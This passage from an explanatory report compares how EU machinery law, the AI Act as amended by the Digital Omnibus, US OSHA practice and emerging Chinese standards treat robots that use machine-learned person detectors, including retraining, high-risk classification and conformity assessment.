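Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification may not cover retraining that makes a person detector worse. Suppose a plant adds its own pictures and the detector then misses twice as many people. The risk has clearly increased, but the sensible remedy is to restore the old network, not to add a guard. Recital 26 uses a broader test, whether the change requires "new significant protective measures", but a recital cannot override the definition. Annex III offers better protection because it requires the maker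 to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. A maker should therefore lock the detector against retraining by customers.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems to machinery, in addition to the Machinery Regulation. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus excluded machinery from those requirements on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the exclusion was among the most contentious points in the negotiations. Its supporters argued that two sets of rules would duplicate work and hinder innovation. Medical devices and toys remain fully subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules.

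The signed text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly, including the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amended articles, which let makers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation.

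EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. For the first 18 months of the Machinery Regulation, a machine-learned person detector may have to meet only the general requirements already in Annex III.

The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether these future requirements apply. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The AI Act defines safety components to include a system whose malfunction would endanger people, so a learned controller that could drop a heavy part may qualify. But if the manufacturer can assess the robot alone, the controller is not high-risk. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into its maker's own robot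 would therefore probably not need a notified body or be subject to the requirements due in 2028.

### The United States and China

American law puts most of the duty on the employer. Federal law has no equivalent of items 5 and 6, so a maker can sell a robot with a learned person detector without having an outside body approve the network. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but the employer must comply with the General Duty Clause and with OSHA's other rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout.

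R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary. If an employer ignores it and an accident follows, OSHA can still use the standard as evidence that the hazard was well known and that a remedy existed. Federal law does not require American safety certification for industrial and collaborative robots, although customers may demand it and a March 2026 export guide from China's Ministry of Commerce calls it mandatory.

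OSHA requires some equipment, mainly electrical, to be approved by a recognised laboratory. That approval shows that a product met particular test standards, but it does not establish a network's miss rate unless one of those standards covers it. The maker's other incentive is the threat of a lawsuit, as in the Williams case. The National Commission on Robotics Act, a House bill from early 2026, would create an advisory commission on the industry but would not require approval before sale.

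The American system lets makers change their software faster and leaves more of the checking to employers, who are usually less able than a notified body to examine a neural network. The European system requires an earlier check, but it is still unclear when that check is compulsory for a frozen network.

China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for future standards on humanoids and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). Its six parts range from basic terms and components to complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Many Chinese national standards are recommendations, marked "GB/T", which do not bind makers by themselves. China's programme could produce detailed tests for humanoids sooner than Europe's, but a Chinese test result would not give presumption of conformity in the EU.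 Chinese companies exported about $460 million of robots to Europe in 2025, 47% more than in 2024, and any robots they supply to the EU from 20 January 2027 will have to meet the Regulation.
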